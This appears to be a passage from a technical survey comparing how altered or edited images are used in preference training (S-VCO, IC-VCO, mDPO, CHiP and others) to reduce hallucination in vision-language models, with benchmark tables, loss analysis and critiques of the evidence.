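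The original captions were short and had no questions, so GPT-4o wrote a question for each pair of captions, then reworded the question and both answers to sound more natural. In one example, the captions differ only in whether a woman sweeping the floor has blonde or black hair. The new question asks about her hair color and clothes, and both answers list the same white skirt, shirt and apron. Having one model reword both answers should reduce differences in style between them.

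### S-VCO's results by benchmark

Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, a newer model that accepts several images at once. The table compares S-VCO with ordinary DPO on the same MVC data. Higher scores are better except in the first row.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, before | DPO | S-VCO | Interleave, before | DPO | S-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 57% | 53% | 46% | 46% | 38% | 35% |
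| CV-Bench, visual perception | 59.3 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| MMVP, images that CLIP confuses | 56.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| RealworldQA, everyday scenes | 35.3 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| MM-Vet, varied questions | 30.5 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench, open conversation | 61.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| TextVQA, reading text | 46.4 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
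| ScienceQA, school science | 66.8 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 73.9 |

S-VCO lowered the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate of both models by 11 points, or about 11 of the 96 questions. The results were most disappointing on MMVP, which, like MVC's filter, uses pairs of images that CLIP encodes similarly. LLaVA-1.5 did not improve on it, while the Interleave model gained four points.

Much of S-VCO's improvement comes from its dataset, MVC. Averaged over all measures, S-VCO improved LLaVA-1.5 by 12.2% relative to its starting scores. Ordinary DPO, which never compares two images, improved it by 7.5% when trained on MVC, but by only 0.8% when trained on the Silkie data that mDPO used. For the Interleave model, the gains were 8.6% with S-VCO and 4.7% with DPO on MVC, while DPO on the Silkie data made no real difference.

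These averages are probably somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues saved many versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks. They did this for every method, so the selection inflates the gains over the starting model more than the differences between methods.

They also found that S-VCO helped most on benchmarks where the starting model lost the most accuracy without images. But the three benchmarks with the largest drops, MMHal-Bench, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, are also the three on which GPT-4 grades free-form answers, so a change in answer style could produce the same trend.

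Three ablations used the Interleave model. In one, removing the second half of the loss lowered the average gain from 8.6% to 6.0% and raised the hallucination rate from 35% to 39%. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the shortcut objection, and the result is consistent with it. However, the ablated version also learned from only one of the two answers in each pair, so the full version had more to learn from.

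Training on unfiltered pairs with their original captions gave a gain of 6.8%. It left the hallucination rate at 35% and slightly raised the scores on CV-Bench, RealworldQA and LLaVA-Bench, so the filter and the rewording seem useful but not essential. Ordinary fine-tuning on both images with their correct answers lowered the average by 2.0%, so the benefit depends on contrasting right and wrong combinations of image and answer.

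### IC-VCO's objection to generated and retrieved images

In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (ICML 2026), Deng, Zou and colleagues object to the images that S-VCO and similar methods use. A text description can't list everything in a photograph, so a generator drawing a new picture of "a blue mug to the left of a laptop" has to invent the desk, the light and the background. A retrieved photograph also shows a different scene. They count V-DPO's images among the synthetic ones, although V-DPO repaints only one region of a photograph.

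Symmetric pairs prevent the model from gaining by rejecting a style, but they don't make a comparison difficult. If the second image shows a different room, a detailed answer about it is wrong for the original photograph in many ways, and the model can detect the mismatch from any of them without using the mug. If only the mug changes, the model has to use it to tell which answer fits the photograph.

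Deng and colleagues therefore make one small change to each original photograph. Their edited images had an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 94.7 out of 100, compared with 72.9 for synthetic images from the data for SymMPO, the symmetric method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. The edited pairs were also harder to learn, as during training the model ranked the right answer above the wrong one less often on them than on the synthetic pairs.

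Another way to avoid synthetic images is to pair two real ones. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes Pair-DPO, which matches each microscope slide of tissue with a real slide that has the opposite verified finding. This works where experts have already labelled many images for the same finding, but ordinary photographs rarely come in such pairs.

### The mug in the editing pipeline

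IC-VCO's pipeline starts with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For example, the preferred answer might be "The red mug is to the left of the laptop" and the rejected one "A blue mug is to the left of the laptop, next to a phone."

1. QwenVL-Plus, a large vision-language model, plans the edit. It finds a false detail in the rejected answer and writes an instruction that would make it true, such as "Change the red mug to blue." The instruction must not alter the background, the overall style or the structure of the scene.
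2. The same model rewrites the preferred answer with as few changes as possible, giving "The blue mug is to the left of the laptop." The old rejected answer wouldn't do, because the edited photograph still contains no phone.
3. The pipeline records which words differ, here "red" and "blue", for later use in the loss.
4. Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, carries out the instruction. The pipeline first pads the photograph to a square, then removes the padding and restores the original size. Stretching the photograph instead would have shifted the laptop and everything else slightly.
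5. QwenVL-Plus checks the edited photograph. It discards the sample if the mug is still red or if other objects have changed noticeably. If the new answer contains a small mistake, such as "blue" for a mug that came out purple, it corrects the text.

When a rejected answer contains no detail that an editor could make true, the planner instead chooses a detail from the preferred answer and contradicts it. This was necessary for 3,715 of the 19,453 finished samples.

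About 91% of the 21,400 starting examples passed the checks. Each edit took about 14 seconds on one Nvidia H20 processor, so the finished images took roughly 76 hours in total, not counting the calls to QwenVL-Plus.

The set contains 10,632 attribute changes, 7,993 changes in whether an object is present and only 828 changes in relations. Relation changes may be rare partly because of the rule against structural changes, since moving the mug to the other side of the laptop alters the layout more than repainting it. The starting answers may also contain few errors about relations.

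Neither the pass rate nor the CLIP score shows how many accepted edits are wrong. The planner also checks the edits, so it may repeat its own mistakes. A high CLIP similarity is not evidence that an edit succeeded, because an unchanged photograph would score 100.

The editor may also leave invisible traces across the whole photograph. A symmetric loss keeps the model from lowering its loss just by rejecting images that contain these traces. A developer could reduce the remaining difference between the original and edited images by also passing the original through the editor, with an instruction to change nothing.

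### Why the normalising term remains

Deng and colleagues' other objection is the one that Liu and colleagues had raised in 2025, that the image preference loss drops a partition function, or normalising term, that doesn't cancel. In DPO's derivation, the reward of an answer is βR(m,y) + β log Z(m,q), with

$$Z(m,q) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|m,q)\,e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}$$

Z is the same for two answers to one image. For one answer and two images, the difference in reward is

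$$r(m,q,y) - r(m',q,y) = \beta\,[R(m,y) - R(m',y)] + \beta\log\frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)}$$

The image preference loss leaves out the last term, which nobody can calculate exactly in practice because Z sums over every possible answer. Deng and colleagues describe this term as an uncontrolled offset that varies between pairs. Liu and colleagues interpret it as the difference in how well the reference model answers with each image. They argue that ignoring it prevents training from weighting each pair according to its images.

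Suppose the only possible answers are "red" and "blue", a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. If the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% for the original photograph ("red") and 40% for the edited one ("blue"), the missing term is about 0.08. Including it would change the pair's weight at the first training step from 0.50 to 0.48.

With a small β, β log Z is close to the highest reward among reasonably likely answers. Both photographs of the mug have a fully correct answer, so the difference in β log Z between them is small. If the best answer to a black image had a reward near zero, the difference would be close to 1 and the weight would drop to about 0.27. These values depend on the assumed rewards, but they suggest that the objection matters more for destroyed images than for carefully edited ones.

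### Can the image loss stand without DPO's derivation?

A defender could reply that the image loss doesn't need the derivation. Wu and colleagues come close to this position when they call for a purely contrastive method instead of a preference method, but they don't discuss the normalising term. The fuller reply below is an analysis of the formulas, not a published defense.

A contrastive loss only needs to rank the right combination of image and text above the wrong one. The image preference loss does this with or without the missing term, which affects the strength of each update but not its direction. But omitting the term gives up DPO's guarantee that the loss targets the model with the best balance between reward and drift, so the amount of separation it requires from each pair has no clear justification.

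The reply is stronger for symmetric pairs, because the two missing terms have opposite signs. The image comparisons also add up to the same total as the corresponding answer comparisons:

$$[R(m,y) - R(m',y)] + [R(m',y') - R(m,y')] = [R(m,y) - R(m,y')] + [R(m',y') - R(m',y)]$$

The left side compares two images for each answer, and the right side compares two answers for each image. At the first training step every comparison has the same weight, so the two versions of the loss have identical gradients. The gradients differ later, when the individual weights change.

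For SymMPO, Liu and colleagues pair each photograph with its nearest neighbor in the dataset by CLIP similarity and automatically generate a preferred answer for each. SymMPO compares the two answers on the same image, so its normalizing terms cancel exactly. It does this for both images, and a further term encourages the two comparisons to have similar margins. The loss also includes ordinary DPO and an anchor. With the same data and LLaVA-1.5-7B, the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate was 49.0% for DPO, 50.0% for mDPO and 42.7% for SymMPO. On Object HalBench, however, the response-level rate was 12.9% for DPO, 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that their generated answers contain errors about fine details.

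Exact cancellation isn't sufficient, either, since ordinary DPO has it too and a model can still lower that loss without using the image.

Deng and colleagues tested the practical effect of the missing term by comparing images instead of answers. This lowered the average benchmark score by 1.97 points on synthetic pairs and 0.56 points on edited ones. The result counts against the contrastive reply, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the normalising term, because the two comparisons can also differ in difficulty, which changes the weights during training.

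### Showing both images at once

IC-VCO removes the mismatch by giving the model both images in every comparison. The original and the edited photograph form a list M, and an added instruction, such as "respond based on the first image," identifies the one to describe. If q₁ is the question with this instruction, the loss is

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|M,q_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|M,q_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|M,q_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|M,q_1)}\right]\right)$$

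Both answers now have the same input, so the normalising term cancels. For the mug, the model sees both photographs and learns to prefer "red" when the instruction refers to the original. A second loss trains it to prefer "blue" when the instruction refers to the edited photograph. The order of the images is random, so the model can't learn to assume the first one is the original.

People usually give a model one image, so IC-VCO also trains on each photograph alone with ordinary DPO. In this part, the loss covers only the words that differ between the answers. Both parts include anchor terms like mDPO's.

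A distillation term connects the two parts. Let p₂ be the probability, according to the loss, that the right answer wins when the model sees both images, and p₁ the same probability with one image. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\big[p_2\log p_1 + (1-p_2)\log(1-p_1)\big]$$

It applies only when p₂ is above one half and p₁ is below p₂, so an unreliable comparison doesn't serve as a target. It adjusts only p₁, since it aims to raise the one-image result to the two-image result.

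With the published settings, distillation adds little because ordinary DPO already pushes the one-image comparison in the same direction. If p₂ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.6, distillation increases that push by about 13%, and the increase can't exceed about 17%.

### What IC-VCO changed

Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B and tested them on five benchmarks. HallusionBench and AMBER's yes-or-no questions test for hallucinations. CRPE tests how well models recognize objects and relations, R-Bench tests how well they handle distorted images, and BLINK covers 14 kinds of visual perception. The table shows scores before and after IC-VCO training on the edited pairs.

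| Measure | Interleave, before | IC-VCO | OneVision, before | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five benchmarks | 59.1 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| HallusionBench, all questions | 55.6 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 62.5 |
| AMBER, attributes | 80.0 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 88.0 |
| AMBER, existence | 89.0 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| AMBER, relations | 74.5 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| CRPE, existence | 92.0 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
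| CRPE, relations | 60.2 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 72.5 |
| BLINK | 45.1 | 49.4 | 44.8 | 49.0 |

Both models improved by more than four points on average. Some of this gain may come from an earlier stage, in which Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers. A fairer measure of IC-VCO is its lead over the strongest other preference method trained on the same data after the same kind of fine-tuning. That lead was 1.2 points for Interleave and 0.5 for OneVision on edited pairs, and 1.2 and 0.3 on synthetic pairs. The paper gives no error ranges, so the smaller leads are uncertain.

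Both models ended with a lower relation score on AMBER than they started with. Deng and colleagues suggest that the shortage of relation edits is partly responsible, which seems plausible. But on CRPE, relation scores rose by 4.7 and 7.3 points, so the models didn't simply become worse at relations.

All five benchmarks use short answers that a program can reduce to yes, no or one of several options. The results therefore don't show whether IC-VCO reduces invented objects in long descriptions, which most earlier papers measured with Object HalBench.

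The ablations used the Interleave model and edited pairs:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full IC-VCO | 63.35 |
| No distillation | 63.04 |
| No restriction to the changed words | 63.10 |
| No one-image training | 62.69 |
| No anchor terms | 61.15 |

The anchor terms, which mDPO had introduced two years earlier, made by far the largest difference. Removing distillation lowered the score by only 0.31 points, as expected from its small share of the update. A model trained only on two images at a time still scored 62.69, so most of what it learned carried over to questions about a single image.

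Image order also affected the two-image comparison. Late in training, accuracy was 8.4 percentage points higher when the image to describe came second. The difference was only 0.6 points for one-image comparisons, so the bias barely carried over to ordinary use.

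## What controlled comparisons of the strategies show

The methods described so far differ in their models, training data and losses as well as their altered images, so their main results are weak evidence about which alteration works best. Four papers include experiments that change only the altered image. Two more compare sets of image pairs, but in those comparisons the answers change as well as the images.

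### Crops, noise and images with no evidence left

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B with mDPO four times, each time with a different kind of altered image. The last row of the table comes from their ablation that removes the image preference loss but keeps the answer loss and the anchor.

| Altered image | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, mention level | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
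|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0% | 4.6% | 2.96 | 42% |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 32.3% | 5.9% | 2.82 | 44% |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7% | 5.4% | 2.92 | 42% |
| Random image | 40.7% | 6.6% | 2.81 | 46% |
| No image loss | 40.3% | 7.1% | 2.36 | 53% |

At the response level, training against a random image was no better than leaving out the image loss. Wang and colleagues explain that random images are too easy to identify. This fits how the loss behaves, because an easy pair loses its influence after a few training steps.

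On MMHal-Bench, however, the random images raised the score from 2.36 to 2.81 and lowered the hallucination rate by seven points, or about seven questions. One possible but untested explanation is that the two benchmarks require different skills. A model can often answer MMHal-Bench's specific questions by guessing from the wording, so a random image may be enough to teach the model to use the picture at all. Describing a photograph without inventing objects requires closer checking, which a random image doesn't teach.

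The smaller crop beat the random image by 13.7 points, more than three times the sampling error for 300 descriptions. Its leads over the larger crop and the MoCo v2 augmentation are less than twice the sampling error, so the order of those three is uncertain. MoCo v2 uses its mixture of changes to teach an image model that two altered copies show the same picture. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that these changes may not make the image clearly worse. The augmentation still did eight points better than using no image loss.

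*CHiP* (2025) includes a similar experiment on LLaVA-1.6-7B with five kinds of altered image. The row without the image loss keeps all three text losses.

| Altered image | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench, mention level | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 500 steps | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.9 | 39.6% |
| Crop | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.8 | 40.6% |
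| Rotation, 10–80 degrees | 7.8% | 4.4% | 2.8 | 43.8% |
| Black | 9.4% | 5.0% | 2.4 | 43.8% |
| Random image | 10.9% | 5.9% | 2.9 | 41.7% |
| No image loss | 9.2% | 5.8% | 2.7 | 42.4% |

Black and random images again did no better at the response level than training without the image loss. The random image again did better on MMHal-Bench, where its score matched that of noise. But its hallucination rate there was lower than the rate without the image loss by the equivalent of less than one question.

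Noise led cropping by about three of 300 descriptions, so this experiment doesn't establish that noise is better. Noise also led rotation by only nine. Its leads over black and random images were larger, at more than twice the sampling error.

### Where rotation and black images change places

In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the same five alterations on a different task. Their model writes alt-text, the short image descriptions that blind and low-vision people use online. It receives an image and the text of the social media post it appeared in.

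They first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6-7B on about 202,000 alt-texts written by Twitter and Pinterest users, then trained it on preference pairs in which the user's alt-text was preferred over a worse one from Gemini, a commercial model. Their loss has seven terms, one for each combination of changes to the image, the post and the answer. Four of these terms use the altered image, and only one of those four changes the image alone.

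The table shows results on 1,702 Pinterest images. All three measures compare the model's text with the user's alt-text, and higher scores are better. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the collection.

| Altered image | CIDEr | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 700 steps | 207.98 | 39.54 | 40.60 |
| Crop | 205.17 | 39.15 | 39.02 |
| Black | 200.39 | 39.41 | 40.41 |
| Random image | 194.71 | 37.63 | 39.44 |
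| Rotation | 191.37 | 37.23 | 37.47 |

Rotation came third in *CHiP* but last here. Black images moved ahead of it and even beat crops on ROUGE-L and METEOR. Ordinary DPO reached a CIDEr score of 157.73, but it lacks the terms that change the post as well as the altered images. Fu and colleagues report no run that removes only the altered images, so the table doesn't show whether any of the five did harm.

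The row for random images may also be wrong. Its scores match, to two decimal places, those from an ablation in which Fu and colleagues removed three of the seven loss terms. BLEU4, a fourth measure, also matches. Two separate training runs are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so one of the rows is probably a copying error.

Feng and colleagues compared their selected masks with four alternatives in 2026. Their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are as follows:

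| Altered image | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER, mention level | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected mask, 9% of the image | 3.03 | 36% | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Crop | 2.69 | 42% | 2.1% | 11.3% |
| Black | 2.90 | 41% | 2.4% | 12.3% |
| Rotation, 10–80 degrees | 2.47 | 46% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Random blocks, 30% of the image | 2.64 | 42% | 2.8% | 14.1% |
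| No image loss, on the likelier reading | 2.81 | 38% | 2.5% | not given |

The last row depends on how one reads the ablation's ambiguous labels. On the likelier reading, crops, rotation and random blocks all gave worse MMHal-Bench results than training without the image loss, so a badly chosen alteration could be worse than omitting that loss. On the other reading, training without the image loss gave a score of 2.44 and a hallucination rate of 45%, and nearly every alteration helped.

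Feng and colleagues attribute the success of their masks to removing the key content, and argue that random blocks, rotation and crops leave too much of the image visible. But their own masks leave 91% of the image uncovered and the random blocks only 70%, so the amount left visible can't be the whole explanation. Either the choice of region or the size of the mask could explain the difference. The comparison doesn't include randomly placed 9% masks, which would separate the two.

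Black images had the second-best MMHal-Bench score with PEA-DPO and the worst in *CHiP*. The difference in loss may partly explain this. An easy pair soon stops affecting training under *CHiP*'s loss, but PEA-DPO's large margin keeps the effect at full strength for much longer, even for a black image. If so, the best alteration depends on the loss, and a ranking from one method may not hold for another.

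In all three papers, cropping did better than rotation on every measure except one, where they tied. This would be expected if the altered image must no longer support the answer, since a crop can cut out an object the answer mentions, such as a red mug, while a rotated photograph still shows it.

### Edited images against newly generated ones

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) compares slightly edited versions of the original photograph with entirely new images generated from text. The experiment covers six training methods and two models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks.

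| Training method | Interleave, generated | Interleave, edited | OneVision, generated | OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

The edited pairs gave a better average in all 12 cases, by 0.08 to 1.23 points, which is more consistent than any result for the simpler alterations. The edited set was about 9% smaller, so extra data can't explain the gains. However, the 12 cases aren't independent, because they share two datasets, two models and five benchmarks.

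The experiment also changes the answers, because each edited photograph comes with a minimally reworded answer. The two answers in a pair are therefore unusually similar, which could help a model even if it never compared two images. Ordinary DPO, which compares only answers, gained 1.11 points on OneVision, more than mDPO, S-VCO, SymMPO or IC-VCO did. Much of the improvement on that model could therefore come from the text.

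The gains were also uneven across abilities. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, scores for object existence rose in all 12 cases. Scores for relations fell in nine of them, which fits the small number of relation edits in the data. Attribute scores on OneVision fell slightly with all six methods, although more than half of the edits change an attribute. If the edits mainly taught the models to check fine details, one would expect attribute scores to rise.

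In 2025, Wu and colleagues made a looser comparison between two datasets that differ in their questions, answers and images. They trained models with DPO and mDPO, once on the Silkie data and once on MVC, their set of contrasting image pairs. The table shows the average improvement over the starting model.

| Training method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Silkie | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MVC | Interleave, Silkie | Interleave, MVC |
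|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.8% | 7.5% | −0.1% | 4.7% |
| mDPO | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

MVC helped DPO on both models, but it helped mDPO on only one. With mDPO on LLaVA-1.5, MVC raised accuracy on CV-Bench from 53.2% to 59.4% but lowered it on RealworldQA from 44.2% to 35.2%. DPO doesn't compare images, so its gains again suggest that an important part of the benefit comes from the questions and answers. Wu and colleagues' test of S-VCO on unfiltered pairs has a similar limitation, because those pairs also kept their original captions.

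### Does similarity help, or loss of evidence?

*CHiP* and *MCM-DPO* conclude that an altered image works better when it is similar to the original. Feng and colleagues conclude that it works better when key content is missing. These conclusions seem to conflict, because removing content normally makes an image less similar to the original.

They are compatible if similarity and loss of evidence are separate quantities. Similarity compares two images, for example through the cosine of their CLIP vectors, and doesn't involve the answer. Loss of evidence depends on the answer. Suppose p* is the probability that a model would give the answer if it read both images correctly. The loss of evidence is then

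$$E = \log p^*(y|m,q) - \log p^*(y|m',q)$$

For a black image, E is usually large and similarity is low. If an editor turns the red mug blue, E is large for "The mug is red" and zero for "There is a laptop on the desk", but the similarity between the two photographs is the same for both statements. The table gives examples for the answer "The mug is red."

| | The answer loses its support | The answer is still true |
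|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original | The mug is blue, or a mask covers it | A mask covers bare desk |
| Very different from the original | A black image or a random photograph | A painting of the same desk |

The loss function gives a reason to prefer the top left cell, since pairs in the right column are mislabelled and those in the bottom left cell are easy. Among images that remove the evidence, those more similar to the original should therefore work better. Removing the evidence should also help when the images are already similar.

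Most of the results fit this account. Rotation leaves the evidence in place and does worse than cropping. Black and random images remove the evidence but are easy to recognise, and they do poorly on Object HalBench. PEA-DPO's selection rule picks the candidate with the lowest CLIP similarity, which looks like the opposite of *CHiP*'s advice, but it also fits. All 30 candidates keep 91% of the image, so the rule picks the one that has lost the most content from a set of images that are still fairly similar to the original.

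*CHiP* attributes the poor result for rotation to the large change in visual tokens, the pieces into which the model divides an image. This explanation is less convincing, because cropping an image and enlarging the crop also changes nearly all of these tokens, and cropping worked well. A simpler explanation is that most answers remain true after the image is rotated.

The noise results in *MCM-DPO* fit less well. Fu and colleagues trained with five amounts of noise:

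| Noise steps | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 188.29 | 37.40 |
| 500 | 194.55 | 38.00 |
| 700 | 207.98 | 40.60 |
| 800 | 205.37 | 40.97 |
| 1,000 | 204.17 | 41.35 |

The most similar images gave the worst results on both measures, and the least similar gave the best METEOR score. This counts against a general rule that similarity helps. The results at low noise fit the account above, since mild noise leaves the alt-text true. If 1,000 steps of noise destroyed the image, scores at that level should decline clearly. CIDEr declined only slightly, but this may be because a gentle noise schedule left large shapes visible.

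The crop results in mDPO are ambiguous because 0–20% may be the share of the image kept or the share removed. It is probably the share kept, in which case the less similar crop performed better, which would favor removing evidence. If it is the share removed, the more similar crop performed better, which would favor keeping the altered image close to the original.

None of these experiments varies one quantity while measuring the other and holding it constant. The comparison of edited and generated images comes closest to isolating similarity, since both kinds of image are meant to contradict the original answer. The edited images are much closer to the originals by CLIP similarity, but the answers also changed, so it is hard to attribute the gain to similarity.

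To test the effect of removing evidence, a developer could cover the mug in one copy of an image and an equally large area of bare desk in another, keep only pairs of copies with nearly equal CLIP similarity to the original, and train one model on each set with the same answers and loss. If the model trained on covered mugs did clearly better, similarity couldn't be the reason.

Wu and colleagues' filter doesn't separate the two quantities either, because SigLIP and DINOv2 similarity compare only the images. A pair can pass the filter because the background differs, even if the detail in the answer is the same.

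### How far to trust the rankings

In each of the four comparisons of simple alterations, the strategy that the paper recommends scores best. Wang and colleagues recommend small crops, *CHiP* and *MCM-DPO* recommend noise, and Feng and colleagues recommend their selected masks. Developers often try several strategies and adopt the one that scores best, in which case the recommended strategy is bound to win even if no one favored their own method.

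This kind of selection still exaggerates the winner's lead. The five response-level rates in *CHiP* average about 7.8%. If all five strategies were equally good, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 3.6 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap is 6.0 points, so the strategies probably differ, but a large part of the gap could be due to chance. The 3.6-point estimate assumes independent errors and leaves out differences between training runs.

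All four comparisons give one figure per strategy, with no error range. Two runs with the same settings can give different models, because the order of the data and the positions of the crops are random, and those differences could be large. Three runs of each strategy would show whether a lead such as 4.9% over 5.8% holds when the random seed changes.

The winning strategies also benefited from more tuning. *CHiP* chose 500 noise steps using Object HalBench, the benchmark on which noise then had its clearest lead. Fu and colleagues chose 700 steps using the Pinterest test set. At 500 steps, their noise would have scored below crops and black images and about level with random images. Changing the number of steps moved the CIDEr score by about 20 points, more than the roughly 17 points from changing the strategy. A fair comparison would tune the crop size and rotation angle just as carefully,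 using data separate from the test data.

Agreement between *CHiP* and *MCM-DPO* is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams. Six of the seven people who wrote *CHiP* also wrote *MCM-DPO*, and both papers used LLaVA-1.6-7B.

The benchmarks are also incomplete. None of the four comparison tables reports coverage, so shorter descriptions could explain part of any lead. Object HalBench scores barely reflect what an alteration teaches about colors or positions. The alt-text measures score similarity to a user's wording and don't count hallucinations.

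All of these models are also old by the standards of October 2026. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the compute to test the latest models. A stronger model may already distinguish a noised or cropped copy from the original almost perfectly, which would make simple alterations less useful. It may also rely less on guesses, so any image loss could help less.

No study has compared noise, crops, masks, object removal and diffusion edits all with the same model, answers and loss. In particular, it is unclear how much better a careful edit is than a crop, which takes almost no work to make.

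### What each strategy costs

The training cost per altered image is the same for every strategy, so the difference lies in making the images.

| Strategy | Work for one altered image |
|---|---|
| Crop, rotation, black image or noise | Simple operations on pixels, with no model |
| Random image | Picking another image from the training set |
| Selected mask, as in PEA-DPO | 30 masked copies and 31 passes through CLIP's image encoder |
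| Object removal, as in AdaViP | About 47 calls to mostly small models, for ten tags and an answer of five sentences |
| Filtered object masking, as in HII-DPO | At least two detector calls and ten full descriptions |
| Diffusion edit, as in IC-VCO | Planning and checking by a large vision-language model, and about 14 seconds of editing |

PEA-DPO's masks need the least computation of the methods that use a model. Masking 13,000 images requires about 403,000 passes through the encoder, which would take less than half an hour at 300 images per second. Feng and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation but call it manageable.

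Diffusion editing takes about as much computation as a small training run. Training LLaVA-1.6-7B with *CHiP* on about 5,000 examples took roughly three hours on four H100 processors, or 12 processor-hours. Editing 5,000 photographs at 14 seconds each would take about 19 hours on one H20, a slower chip, not counting calls to the planner. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* acknowledges the computation required and warns that the outside models can add their own biases, checking errors and editing artifacts. Its data are public, so other developers can use the images without repeating the editing.

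For a developer who would otherwise generate new images, editing adds less work than it appears from the table, because a text-to-image model also has to run once per image. The extra work is mostly planning and checking the edits. In the comparison above, editing raised the average score by at most 1.23 points.

Some of the largest differences are between strategies that require almost no compute. In mDPO, using small crops instead of random images lowered the response-level hallucination rate by 13.7 points with no extra model calls.
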